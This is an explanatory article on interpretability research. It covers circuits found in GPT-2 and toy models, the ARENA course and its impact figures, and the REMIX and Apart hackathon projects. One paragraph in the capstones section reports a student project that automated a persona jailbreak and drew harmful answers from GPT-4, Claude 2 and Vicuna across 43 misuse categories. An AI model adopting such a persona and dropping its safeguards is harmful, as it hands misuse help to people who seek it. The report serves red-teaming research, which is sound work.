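The addition paper, on problem 3.8 (grade B), has the best-documented origin of the four. In 2023 Philip Quirke entered an Apart Research hackathon with a hypothesis but no experiments. He wrote that he had been unable to run any because of the deadline and his limited knowledge of neural network analysis and TransformerLens. Quirke explained in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023) that he began from an unexplained graph in an earlier paper by Nanda and colleagues. The graph showed a one-layer model learning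 each of the answer's six digits in a separate sudden improvement, in an order that varied between training runs.

Quirke proposed that the model learns a few small tasks separately for each column, and that some tasks are useless until others work. Adding two digits while ignoring carries gives the right digit about half the time. Including the carry from the column to the right fixes most of the remaining errors. Another task handles columns that add up to 9, which pass on any carry they receive.

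Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, then trained a one-layer model with three heads and tested this account. The model writes the answer from left to right, so unlike a person it must produce the highest digit before it has worked through the carries. Number the columns from the right, and let s(i) be the sum of the two digits in column i. The rule they attribute to the model is:

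answer digit i = (s(i) + c) mod 10

where c is 1 if s(i−1) ≥ 10, or if s(i−1) = 9 and s(i−2) ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Each head handles one of the three columns. Replacing the output of the head that adds column i with its average raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, as expected if they handle carries. Quirke and Barez think the MLP then looks up the answer from 60 possible combinations of the three results (2 × 3 × 10), but acknowledge they did not prove this experimentally.

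The rule looks back only two columns, so it should fail when a carry has to travel further. Applying it by hand to 445 + 555 shows where:

| Column | s(i) | c under the rule | Digit under the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the hundreds and tens columns each add up to only 9, so the rule finds no carry. Quirke and Barez predicted that the model would do badly on such sums and then confirmed it, although the model handled shorter cases like 45 + 55. This test is much better evidence than an attention plot that looks right, because the explanation could have failed it. They also trained a second model with a different random start, optimiser and output format, and it had the same strengths and weaknesses.

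The model learns the top digits faster and apparently by a different method, which Quirke and Barez did not work out. The listed problem also included subtraction, which they left for later. Still, within about a year a self-described beginner had a peer-reviewed paper, which Quirke and Barez published at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference.

### What negative name movers are for

Two heads in the IOI circuit lower the model's score for the correct name, which is odd in a model trained to predict well. Problem 2.23, graded C, is to find out what these negative name movers, along with the regular and backup ones, do outside IOI, and whether the negative ones ever help. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) answered the part about the negative heads. The work came out of the summer 2023 round of MATS, with Nanda as main supervisor, and appeared as a preprint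 that October. Its lead authors were program participants, though one of them, Arthur Conmy, had already co-written the IOI study that first described these heads.

They focused on head 10.7 in GPT-2 small and ran the model on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of its training data. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. So the head does help, by stopping the model from repeating itself. In IOI, the name movers predict a name that has already occurred, and the head suppresses it for the same reason, even though the name is correct there.

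McDougall and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten that the head suppresses most. They then measured how much of the head's work copy suppression accounts for. They deleted everything the head does except two things: attending to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expects next, and lowering the logits of those tokens. Their measure was

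share explained = 1 − (change in output with only copy suppression kept) / (change in output with the head's direct effect removed)

and it came to 76.9%. The change in output is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Restricting the head's attention alone kept 95.2% of the effect, while restricting what it writes kept 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part is therefore in what the head writes.

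The figure is more impressive than a similar score for a circuit because it covers a whole distribution of ordinary text rather than a few hundred sentences from a template. However, it describes only one head out of 144, and McDougall and colleagues say they cannot predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

The result also helps explain why later heads can compensate for the loss of the name movers in IOI. The two negative heads provide 39% of that compensation, because they stop suppressing the name once the name movers no longer predict it. The backup heads supply much of the rest by a different mechanism, which the paper only partly explains.

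Another problem on the list was whether dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this compensation. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so copy suppression's part in the compensation does not require dropout. In GPT-2 Medium, their weights test identified two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name in IOI.

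### How much credit the list deserves

None of the four papers credits the list in its references or acknowledgements. Two other listed problems concern work that was already under way. Problem 6.47 is to build on "Arthur Conmy's work to automatically find circuits", so the method that Conmy and four colleagues published in 2023 did not originate from the list. Problem 3.20 concerns Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in a board game. Nanda worked on this model himself, and a neighbouring row in the Coda document refers readers to his list of Othello projects.

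| Problem | Grade | Who did the work | Known link to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 Acronyms | B | García-Carrasco and colleagues, a university group | None |
| 2.2 Sequences | B | Lan and colleagues, at Apart Research and Oxford | Probably a note in the Coda document |
| 3.8 Addition | B | Quirke and Barez, starting from a hackathon | None, but the idea came from Nanda's earlier work |
| 2.23 Negative heads | C | McDougall and colleagues, in MATS | The list's author supervised it |
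| 6.47 Finding circuits | C | Conmy and colleagues | Already under way |
| 3.20 Othello-GPT | C | Nanda | His own project |

The note on problem 2.2 is the nearest thing to direct evidence that an author had seen the list. In it, an unsigned contributor reports preliminary work at a hackathon "this July" that found components shared between sequence tasks, including head 9.1. This matches the later paper closely enough that the contributor was probably one of its authors, but it is unclear from the note whether they chose the problem from the list or recognised it there afterwards. Someone else signed up for the same problem in April 2024, five months after the preprint came out, so readers evidently could not tell from the document what had been done.

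The projects on addition and the negative heads would probably have gone ahead without the list. Quirke cites the paper and the forum post in which Nanda had described the addition puzzle, which the list repeats as two separate problems on training. McDougall and colleagues could ask Nanda directly, and Conmy already knew about the heads. Nanda clearly influenced both projects, but through his papers and supervision rather than the list.

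It is harder to tell whether the acronym paper came from the list. Its prompts resemble Nanda's example, with invented names followed by an open bracket, and it uses TransformerLens, whose page directs beginners to the list. But anyone who wanted to rule out memorised acronyms would invent names, and English normally introduces acronyms in brackets. García-Carrasco and colleagues say they chose the task because earlier circuit studies had covered only single-token predictions. The list also covers so many of the obvious experiments on GPT-2 small that some papers would match a problem on it by coincidence.

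### Later use, and the readers who left no paper

Of all this work, the automatic method has the clearest record of use by other people. Lan and colleagues describe their pruning as a simpler, coarser version of it, and point out that the automatic method finds the connections in a circuit but leaves researchers to work out what each part does. Methods probably get more use than individual circuits because researchers can apply a method to any task, while a circuit for acronyms is useful mainly to people interested in that task.

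The other follow-ups mostly involve the same people. Lan and colleagues cite the addition paper, but Barez is an author of both. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) also cites it and addresses the half of problem 3.8 that Quirke and Barez had left. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists an ICML 2024 study of self-repair by Nanda and Cody Rushing, who had written the self-repair section of the copy suppression paper. It also lists a later position paper under Quirke's name, from NeurIPS 2025, in favor of requiring leading AI companies to release small "analog" models.

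The clearest revision of an earlier finding was to the IOI work itself. Wang and colleagues had labelled the negative heads by what they did in one kind of sentence. McDougall and colleagues showed that this was one case of a more general behaviour, and concluded that a component can look specialised only because researchers have tested it on a single task. The same could be true of the letter movers, which García-Carrasco and colleagues studied only on acronyms.

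These cases are known because they ended in papers, and nobody recorded how many people tried the same problems and gave up, so the success rate of the list's readers is unknown. Four papers for 339 rows is about 1%, but the share of problems solved may be higher because other papers may answer other rows.

The grades suggest that the trackers and the published papers cover different groups of people. A-grade problems were the most likely to appear in the spreadsheet, but all six problems discussed here are graded B or C. The people who did the longest projects had supervisors, co-authors or a university post, and a journal or conference to report the result in, so they had little need for a shared spreadsheet.

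## The ARENA exercises and what participants did next

Someone who takes a problem from a list has to decide what to measure and when the work is finished, but in an exercise course both are already decided. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time course in London that teaches machine learning for AI safety research, and anyone can use its exercises for free. Callum McDougall, a lead author of the copy suppression paper, founded ARENA.

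In *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the second run of the course in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall trace the material to a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp that Redwood Research had run. Much of the interpretability chapter came from Nanda's notebooks. The first run had only five full-time participants.

On a typical day, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. They spend the last week on a capstone project of their own. ARENA covers travel and accommodation but does not pay a stipend. Applicants take a coding test and an interview, and ARENA says the course is not truly entry-level. Of the 26 people who finished the latest run, in June 2026, 12 held or were studying for a doctorate and eight already had experience in AI safety.

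### Changes to the curriculum

| Version | Dates | Length | Interpretability | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | May–June 2023 | 6 weeks | 8 of 24 taught days | Included four days on training at scale |
| 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | 5 weeks | 1 of 4 taught weeks | Added a week on evaluating language models |
| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 5 weeks | 1 of 4 taught weeks | Added careers advice to the capstone week |
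| 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 5 weeks | 1 of 4 taught weeks | Rebuilt the exercises on AI agents |
| 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 5 weeks | 1 of 4 taught weeks | Almost none |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 1 of 4 taught weeks | Added newer interpretability methods, AI control and a chapter on alignment science |

Version 3.0 ran for four weeks in early 2024 with 11 participants. The five-week version starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations. Interpretability therefore fell from a third of the teaching to a quarter, though it is still a third for someone who skips the first week.

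The reduction was partly deliberate. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that interpretability took up too much of the course. They considered it worth teaching, partly because it gives quick feedback and needs little computing power, but thought it was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much material on it. They wanted to cover other kinds of safety research in the same depth.

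Interpretability has remained popular with participants. In ARENA 7.0, 15 of 29 chose it as their favourite part of the curriculum, and in 8.0 it came first again, with nine of 26. But some participants in 8.0 got through only about half of the interpretability week's material, and one asked whether ARENA should cut back on it because the industry's priorities had shifted.

Many of the interpretability exercises use small models. Participants build GPT-2 and a one-layer transformer from scratch and repeat parts of the IOI study on GPT-2 small. One participant in ARENA 5.0 was pleased to have reproduced results on Othello-GPT. In the evaluations week, participants instead send prompts to current commercial models through their developers' APIs. ARENA's additions for 2026 bring the interpretability material closer to recent research, including exercises on reasoning models and on attribution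 graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model influence one another and its output.

McDougall explains some of these choices in *How ARENA course material gets made*. He looks for an active research topic that teaches both theory and coding and doesn't need too much computing power. He prefers to start from an existing notebook, reproduces the result himself, and turns the steps into exercises, adding hints where he got stuck. Each section should end with something satisfying, such as a plot. For the IOI exercises, he found that path patching had many variants, some of them complicated, so he started with the simplest and built up to the paper's results. These rules are sensible for a course, but they favour topics that already have clean code.

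### Finding induction heads with random tokens

Induction heads are among the first things participants learn to find. The standard test uses a sequence of random tokens, written out twice. With four tokens, the sequence might be:

lamp, seven, frog, if, lamp, seven, frog, if

The first step is to check whether the model uses the repetition. Nothing in the first half helps it predict the next token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so on random text no model can give the right one an average log probability above −10.8, the natural logarithm of 1/50,257. If its predictions are much better in the second half, the model must be using the repetition, because random tokens have no grammar or meaning that could help.

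The second step is to find the heads responsible. Number the positions from 1. At position 5, the current token is "lamp" for the second time. An induction head should attend to position 2, which holds "seven", the token that followed the first "lamp". That is three positions back. The distance is the same throughout the second half, so with n tokens in each half, the score for a head is:

induction score = average of A(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

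Here A(i, j) is the head's attention weight from position i to position j. The table shows this calculation for two heads with invented weights.

| Position | Current token | Position an induction head should attend to | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 2 (seven) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 6 | seven | 3 (frog) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 7 | frog | 4 (if) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 8 | if | 5 (lamp) | 0.65 | 0.20 |
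| **Score** | | | **0.80** | **0.10** |

Head A is a good candidate, but Head B is not, since a head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would score 0.16. Longer sequences make the difference clearer. With 50 tokens in each half, an even spread would score 0.014, while an induction head could still score close to 1.

Students can use the same attention weights to find previous token heads, which attend one position back, and duplicate token heads, which attend n positions back. One run is enough to score every head in the model at all three distances.

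An induction head depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer. In the example, the previous token head copies information about "lamp" into position 2. When "lamp" appears again at position 5, the induction head attends to position 2 because it carries this information. A one-layer model has no earlier layer, so it cannot form an induction head in this way. In a two-layer model, the student can test the explanation by replacing the previous token head's output with its average. The induction score should fall if the explanation is right.

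A high score shows where a head attends but not what it does with the information. To show that the head copies "seven" to the output, the student also has to check that it raises the logit for "seven". This check is worth doing because the induction heads in the IOI circuit had a function other than copying a token to the output.

### Training a model in which features share dimensions

The exercises on superposition follow *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic, and McDougall built them from the notebook that accompanied it. They use a network that has nothing to do with language. It receives a list of numbers x, each representing the strength of one feature, squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

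x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result to the original length. Each column of W is the direction the network uses for one feature. The constants b shift the outputs, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, taking a random value between 0 and 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The network could use its one dimension to represent only the first feature, with W = (1, 0). It then reconstructs the first feature perfectly, and its best output for the second is the constant p/2, that feature's average.

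Alternatively, the two features could share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The next table shows how this second network processes three inputs.

| Input x | Value in the one dimension | Before ReLU | Output x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) | 0.72 |

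When only one feature is active, the other output becomes negative and ReLU removes it, so the reconstruction is perfect. When both are active they partly cancel out, and the network loses information about both. Averaging over all possible inputs gives:

error with a dedicated dimension = p/3 − p²/4

error with a shared dimension = p²/3

| Probability that a feature is active | Dedicated | Shared |
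|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing produces errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², while ignoring the second feature produces an error whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. As features become rarer, p² shrinks much faster than p, so sharing becomes the better option. The two formulas give equal values at p = 4/7, but training can find other weights and constants, so a trained network may switch at a different point.

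The exercises extend this to more features and dimensions. McDougall noticed that the code for one useful measurement was hidden inside a plotting function in Anthropic's notebook, and he made it a separate exercise. The measurement is how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the column for feature i, and Ŵᵢ is that column scaled to length 1. In the shared network, each feature gets 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 of the dimension. In the dedicated network, the first feature gets the whole dimension and the second gets none. If five features are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, each gets 2/5 of a dimension.

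The last part of the exercise set introduces sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Students first apply an SAE to the toy model, where they know the true features and can check whether it finds them. They then explore an SAE already trained on a language model, where the true features are unknown. The toy model shows that a network can benefit from superposition if its inputs are sparse enough, but not how much superposition GPT-2 has or whether GPT-2 arranges its features in the same patterns.

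### What the impact reports measure

ARENA has published a report on each run since 4.0. The figures below come from surveys taken on the last day of the course, and the skill ratings also use a survey taken before it began.

| | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Enjoyment, out of 10 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Interpretability skill, before and after | No comparison | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
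| Reinforcement learning skill | No comparison | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations skill | No comparison | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Confirmed full-time AI safety jobs | 4 | 8 | 4 | None reported | 6 |
| Capstones linked in the report | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Participants rated their own skills out of 10, so the gains reflect confidence as much as ability. They rated themselves higher on specific tasks than on whole subjects. In ARENA 7.0, for example, confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7. This makes sense, because people who have just found a known circuit with a teaching assistant nearby should feel able to find another. But the surveys do not test whether they could do it in a new model without a solution to check.

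The starting scores may also be biased. Some participants in 6.0 told ARENA that they had first rated themselves too highly because they did not yet know what they were missing, which would make the gains look too small. ARENA then asked later groups how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, participants were about equally divided between too high, too low and accurate. In 8.0, most thought their ratings had been accurate, and more thought they had rated themselves too low than too high. So the bias is probably not consistently in one direction.

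A few of the published numbers are inconsistent. The report on ARENA 6.0 gives the starting score for interpretability as 3.7 in its summary but 3.4 in its section on selection. All three starting scores in that section are identical to those for 5.0 and may have been copied by mistake. ARENA's report on 7.0 gives the enjoyment rating for 6.0 as 8.7 instead of 8.9. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall finding that most people enjoyed the course and felt they had learned a lot.

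At least half of the 22 people with confirmed jobs in the table had their offers before the course began. ARENA acknowledges that this was true of most of the eight people with jobs at the end of 5.0, some of whom were continuing existing work. It was also true of all six people with jobs at the end of 8.0. The clearest cases of the course helping are two people in 8.0 and one in 7.0 who were in hiring processes that had begun as a direct result of being at ARENA.

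Enjoyment of the course is a poor guide to whether participants have jobs when it ends. The ARENA 7.0 group enjoyed the course most but reported no confirmed jobs at the end, though four people were in hiring processes and most of the others were applying or planned to apply. The survey was taken on the last day, too early to show how those applications turned out.

O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the participants of ARENA 2.0 after about six months, but the reports on 4.0 to 8.0 contain no follow-up figures for earlier groups. In its call for applicants to ARENA 8.0, the organisation says alumni have joined MATS and other research programs, worked at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and started their own organisations, but it does not say how many did each.

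The closest thing to a longer follow-up is a comment under the report on ARENA 2.0, where an organiser described what the first five participants were doing about a year later. Their work included research internships, an interpretability job at EleutherAI, places in MATS and papers with the researcher Owain Evans. This is a very good record, but it covers only five people from the earliest and smallest group.

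None of the five reports gives the number of papers, preprints or forum posts that participants wrote after the course. The only publication figure is that four ARENA 5.0 participants had published work on AI safety before they arrived.

### Capstones that left the classroom

The best-documented capstones are from 2023. O'Rourke and McDougall describe four and link to write-ups of two. The first of those two projects tried to find the source of goal misgeneralisation in a maze-solving network. Goal misgeneralisation is when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Alex Turner and colleagues had already studied the same network, so the participants could build on their findings.

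The second write-up is about how language models store relevant information and combine it across the positions of a long prompt. It extends a question from the IOI study to longer prompts. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of that study, mentored the project.

A third project had little to do with interpretability. Its participants automated an attack in which a language model takes on a persona willing to ignore the model's safeguards. They got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B, and tested the attack on 43 categories of misuse. The fourth project looked for directions in the activations of GPT2-XL that correspond to truthfulness. Of the four projects, O'Rourke and McDougall describe only the attack as tested on leading commercial models of the time, and it did not require access to their activations.

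All four projects went beyond the prepared exercises, and at least three had experienced mentors or built directly on recent research. O'Rourke and McDougall selected them because they were impressive, so the projects are weak evidence of what a typical capstone is like. The two also report that several participants continued their projects long after the course, and one of the organisers later said that almost half had.

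In later versions, the capstone lasts one week, during which participants also attend careers talks. After 4.0, ARENA wrote that many of the projects could be published and that it wanted to give more help with feedback, write-ups and finding collaborators. Participants in several later runs asked for more time on their projects. A week is enough to test an idea on a small model, but the copy suppression paper, for example, took a team of researchers months. ARENA can reasonably leave that longer work to research programs, but then counting only papers from the course itself would miss much of its effect.

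### Funding and the missing comparison

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, supported ARENA in November 2023, then gave it £245,895 in July 2024 and £817,200 in 2025. The 2024 grant comes to about £7,500 for each of the 33 participants if it paid only for ARENA 4.0. The 2025 grant comes to about £9,700 per participant if it paid only for the three runs from 5.0 to 7.0. Both figures are rough because the grants may also have paid for course development and staff time between runs.

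A commenter on the ARENA 4.0 report cited the first grant and asked how the program had helped four people get jobs within a few weeks, and what would have happened without it. Later information about participants' existing job offers answers part of this question for 5.0 and 8.0. The course can have done little to secure most of those jobs, though it may have made people better at them. ARENA says that 5.0 participants with offers mostly came to learn skills they would need.

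ARENA's wider effect is hard to measure because it selects people who already write good code and care about AI safety, many of whom would probably have found another way into the field. ARENA 8.0 had 571 applicants, and 27 people started the course. Participants' later success could reflect the course, the selection or the value of having ARENA on an application. ARENA's staff have compared people close to the admission threshold and believe that attending made a difference, but they have not published the comparison and accept that the difference could come from the credential.

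Critics also disagree about what ARENA should be compared with. It looks useful compared with studying alone. Participants consistently estimate that they would have needed nine to 11 weeks to learn the material by themselves, and one in eight said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all. It is much less clear whether ARENA is more useful than spending the same four weeks on a series of short research projects. People who can pass the admission test might learn more about research by doing it, but they may need much of ARENA's material before they can do it well. Research programs are also already more common than courses that teach the basics.

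The course may also help people make AI systems more powerful instead of safer. A commenter on the ARENA 2.0 report raised this concern because the engineering skills are the same. An organiser replied that ARENA selected people with a strong interest in safety, and that the median participant put their chance of a career in the field at over 70%. But one participant from that run wrote that there was a good chance they would take a job in capabilities (making models more powerful) because funding for safety research was scarce. A survey of alumni after two or three years would help show how common this is.

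### People who use the materials elsewhere

Far more people have seen the exercises than have attended the course. By the time of the report on ARENA 2.0, the website had received more than 2,800 unique visitors and over 300 people had joined the Slack group for learners. Nanda's MATS group used the material during its training phase, and six of the 15 participants named it among the three most helpful resources. ML4Good, another training program, borrowed parts of the material.

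ARENA has since focused more on these outside learners. After ARENA 5.0, it concluded that supporting people who study alone and groups that run their own versions of the course would do more good than making further small improvements to the London one. In 2026 it moved the material to a new website.

Nobody publishes figures on how many people who study the ARENA exercises on their own finish them, find work or write papers. The London participants are a poor guide, because they passed a selective admission process and had partners and teaching assistants to help when they got stuck. One ARENA 5.0 participant had tried the course at home first and was losing momentum after a week. ARENA plans to add user accounts and progress trackers to the website. These could show how many people complete the exercises, but ARENA would still have to ask them what they did next.

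## Short formats: Redwood's REMIX and the Apart Research hackathons

ARENA spends several weeks on exercises and one on a project. By contrast, Redwood Research planned a week of training followed by at least three weeks of research for the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), held in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23. Apart Research, which ran the hackathon where Philip Quirke presented his hypothesis about addition, gave entrants to its interpretability hackathons a weekend to choose a question, run experiments and hand in a report.

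### A month at Redwood

Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people and offered to pay for their housing, travel and time. It asked for programming skills and knowledge of linear algebra, but not interpretability experience. It wanted many more explanations like the one for IOI, because researchers can learn little from a single circuit about how often its features recur in other tasks or models. Participants would work mainly on one model, probably GPT-2 small.

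| Day | Plan for the training week |
|---|---|
| Monday | Read and edit a network's internal values with Redwood's software |
| Tuesday | Replicate results on induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Investigate the same heads with causal scrubbing |
| Thursday | Replicate results on a small model that judges whether brackets balance |
| Friday | Replicate some of the IOI results |

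Causal scrubbing is Redwood's method for testing an explanation of a model's behaviour. The researcher specifies which internal values matter according to the explanation, and the algorithm replaces the others with values from different inputs. If the model then does worse at the task, the explanation is missing something. Passing the test does not confirm the explanation. Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious results because it expected research by a large group to be unreliable without a common standard of evidence.

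Buck Shlegeris of Redwood guessed in advance that the research would be worthwhile, though he suspected that behaviours like IOI were unusually easy to explain. He added that Redwood was running REMIX partly to train people and to practise managing a large project. Redwood's later page on the program repeats the aims but includes no results. Neither that page nor the announcement gives details of how many people attended, which behaviours they studied or what papers they wrote.

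### How GPT-2 small picks a later year

At least one paper came out of REMIX. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two digits above 32 are a sensible answer. Michael Hanna (University of Amsterdam) and Ollie Liu (University of Southern California) did the first experiments, and Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, supervised. The paper first appeared as a preprint in May 2023.

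Their main measure was:

score = total probability of years after the start year − total probability of the other two-digit years

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. If nearly all its probability went to two-digit years, it gave about 91% to valid answers and 9% to invalid ones. But a model that always answered "99" would score perfectly without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities of the years just before and just after the start year. The year after was on average 6 percentage points more probable.

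They looked for the responsible components with path patching, using a second set of sentences in which the start year ended in 01. With these sentences as input, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01, including wrong answers such as 10. They found the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head, 9.1, then worked backwards from the MLPs to find six more heads.

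The heads attend from the end of the sentence to "32" and copy it to the end. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after 32. The MLP in layer 11 favours roughly the first 50 of those years, which limits the predicted length of the war. The MLP in layer 8 acts mostly through the MLPs in later layers.

No single neuron in these MLPs can make the comparison, because the right cutoff moves with the start year and a neuron's activation only changes the strength of a fixed pattern of raised and lowered logits. Several neurons together can move the cutoff. In an invented example, one neuron raises the logits of every year above 30 and another raises those of every year above 60. If a start year of 32 activates only the first and a start year of 65 activates only the second, the cutoff moves from 30 to 60. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most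 important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10's MLP, the sum was a rough version of greater-than.

They tested the circuit by feeding the 01 sentences to everything outside it. The model still scored 72.7%, about 89% of its normal score. When they fed the 01 sentences only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave wrong years more probability than right ones. These are good results for a circuit that includes MLPs, which the IOI study had left out.

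In the input to the MLPs, the start years are arranged in order, like a number line that the model could use for comparison. But in a causal test, removing the dimensions that contain this arrangement made little difference to performance. A beginner who only plotted the arrangement would probably have reported the number line as the mechanism.

At least four of the seven heads also appear in the circuits for other tasks. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the IOI circuit. Head 8.11 copies a year here and a capital letter in the acronym circuit. Lan and colleagues later found that head 9.1 promotes the next member of a sequence. This overlap supports the copy suppression paper's warning against labelling a head from a single task.

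Hanna and colleagues then tried related prompts, shown here with example words filled in:

| Prompt | Model's prediction | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | Later years, correctly | Keeps 98.8% of performance alone |
| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | Higher prices, correctly | Keeps 88.9% alone |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | Higher numbers, correctly | Keeps 67.8% alone, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
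| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | Later years, wrongly | The model uses the same circuit |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | 32 again, wrongly | The model uses other components |

The last two rows are the most informative. The model uses the circuit on a sentence that should be completed with an earlier year, and fails to use it on one that explicitly requires a larger number. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They could not rule out that the MLPs look up a memorised set of later years for each start year. They described these comparisons as mainly qualitative, and cautioned that they had studied one small model and a simple task.

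### Two hackathon weekends

Apart held interpretability hackathons in November 2022 and January 2023, with Nanda as a judge at both. Teams worked online or at local sites. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (Kran and Nanda, 2022) gives fuller figures for the first event than *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits* (2023) gives for the second.

| | First event | Second event |
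|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–13 November 2022 | 20–22 January 2023 |
| Local sites | 5 | 11 |
| Sign-ups | 147 | Not given |
| People who submitted | About 70 | Not given |
| Entries | 25 | 15 |
| Prize money | $2,200 | $2,200 |

The first event took place a month before Nanda published his list of open problems, and the second event's page, Alignment Jam (2023), linked to the list. One January entry described a task that a toy SoLU model can do and some cases where it fails. The trackers for Nanda's list record no work on toy language models, so they probably missed at least this attempt.

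The November winners' project suited a weekend because it needed only one clear counterexample, and finding one takes much less time than explaining a circuit. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher examined ROME, a published method for editing facts stored in a language model. After an edit placing the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". ROME's own measure of side effects had not detected this problem, so the team proposed a stricter one.

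Alex Foote's winning entry was a method for finding out what a neuron responds to. It takes a passage that strongly activates the neuron, removes words until only the essential ones remain, and then tries substitutes for those. Nanda liked the idea enough to suggest turning it into a tool, but he also found a basic mistake that an experienced supervisor would probably have caught early. A neuron in a GPT-style model cannot receive information from later words, so removing or replacing words after the point of activation reveals nothing.

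In January, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer used Conmy's automatic method to find a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. The circuit kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of the possible head-position combinations. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the result look better than it was, because most positions in the sentence probably had nothing to do with the task. He still called the project "very much the kind of work" he had wanted from the hackathon.

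### The neuron that predicts "an"

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo won the January event with *We Discovered An Neuron*, which they submitted 93 seconds before the deadline. The entry page lists Miller as an AI alignment engineer and Neo as a third-year undergraduate. They extended the entry in a forum post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), where they explain that they wanted to know how a model chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on the next word, which the model has not yet produced.

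They started with GPT-2 small but had so much trouble finding a prompt that made it predict "an" that they moved to GPT-2 Large. The prompt they settled on mentions picking a pear from a pear tree and then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. For the corrupted prompt, they replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made "a" the better answer.

Miller and Neo then narrowed the search in three steps:

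1. They converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. The logit for "an" rose sharply relative to "a" after the MLP in layer 31.
2. They patched that MLP's clean output into the corrupted run, which recovered 49% of the logit difference between the two words.
3. They patched its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so on this prompt the rest of the layer contributed nothing useful.

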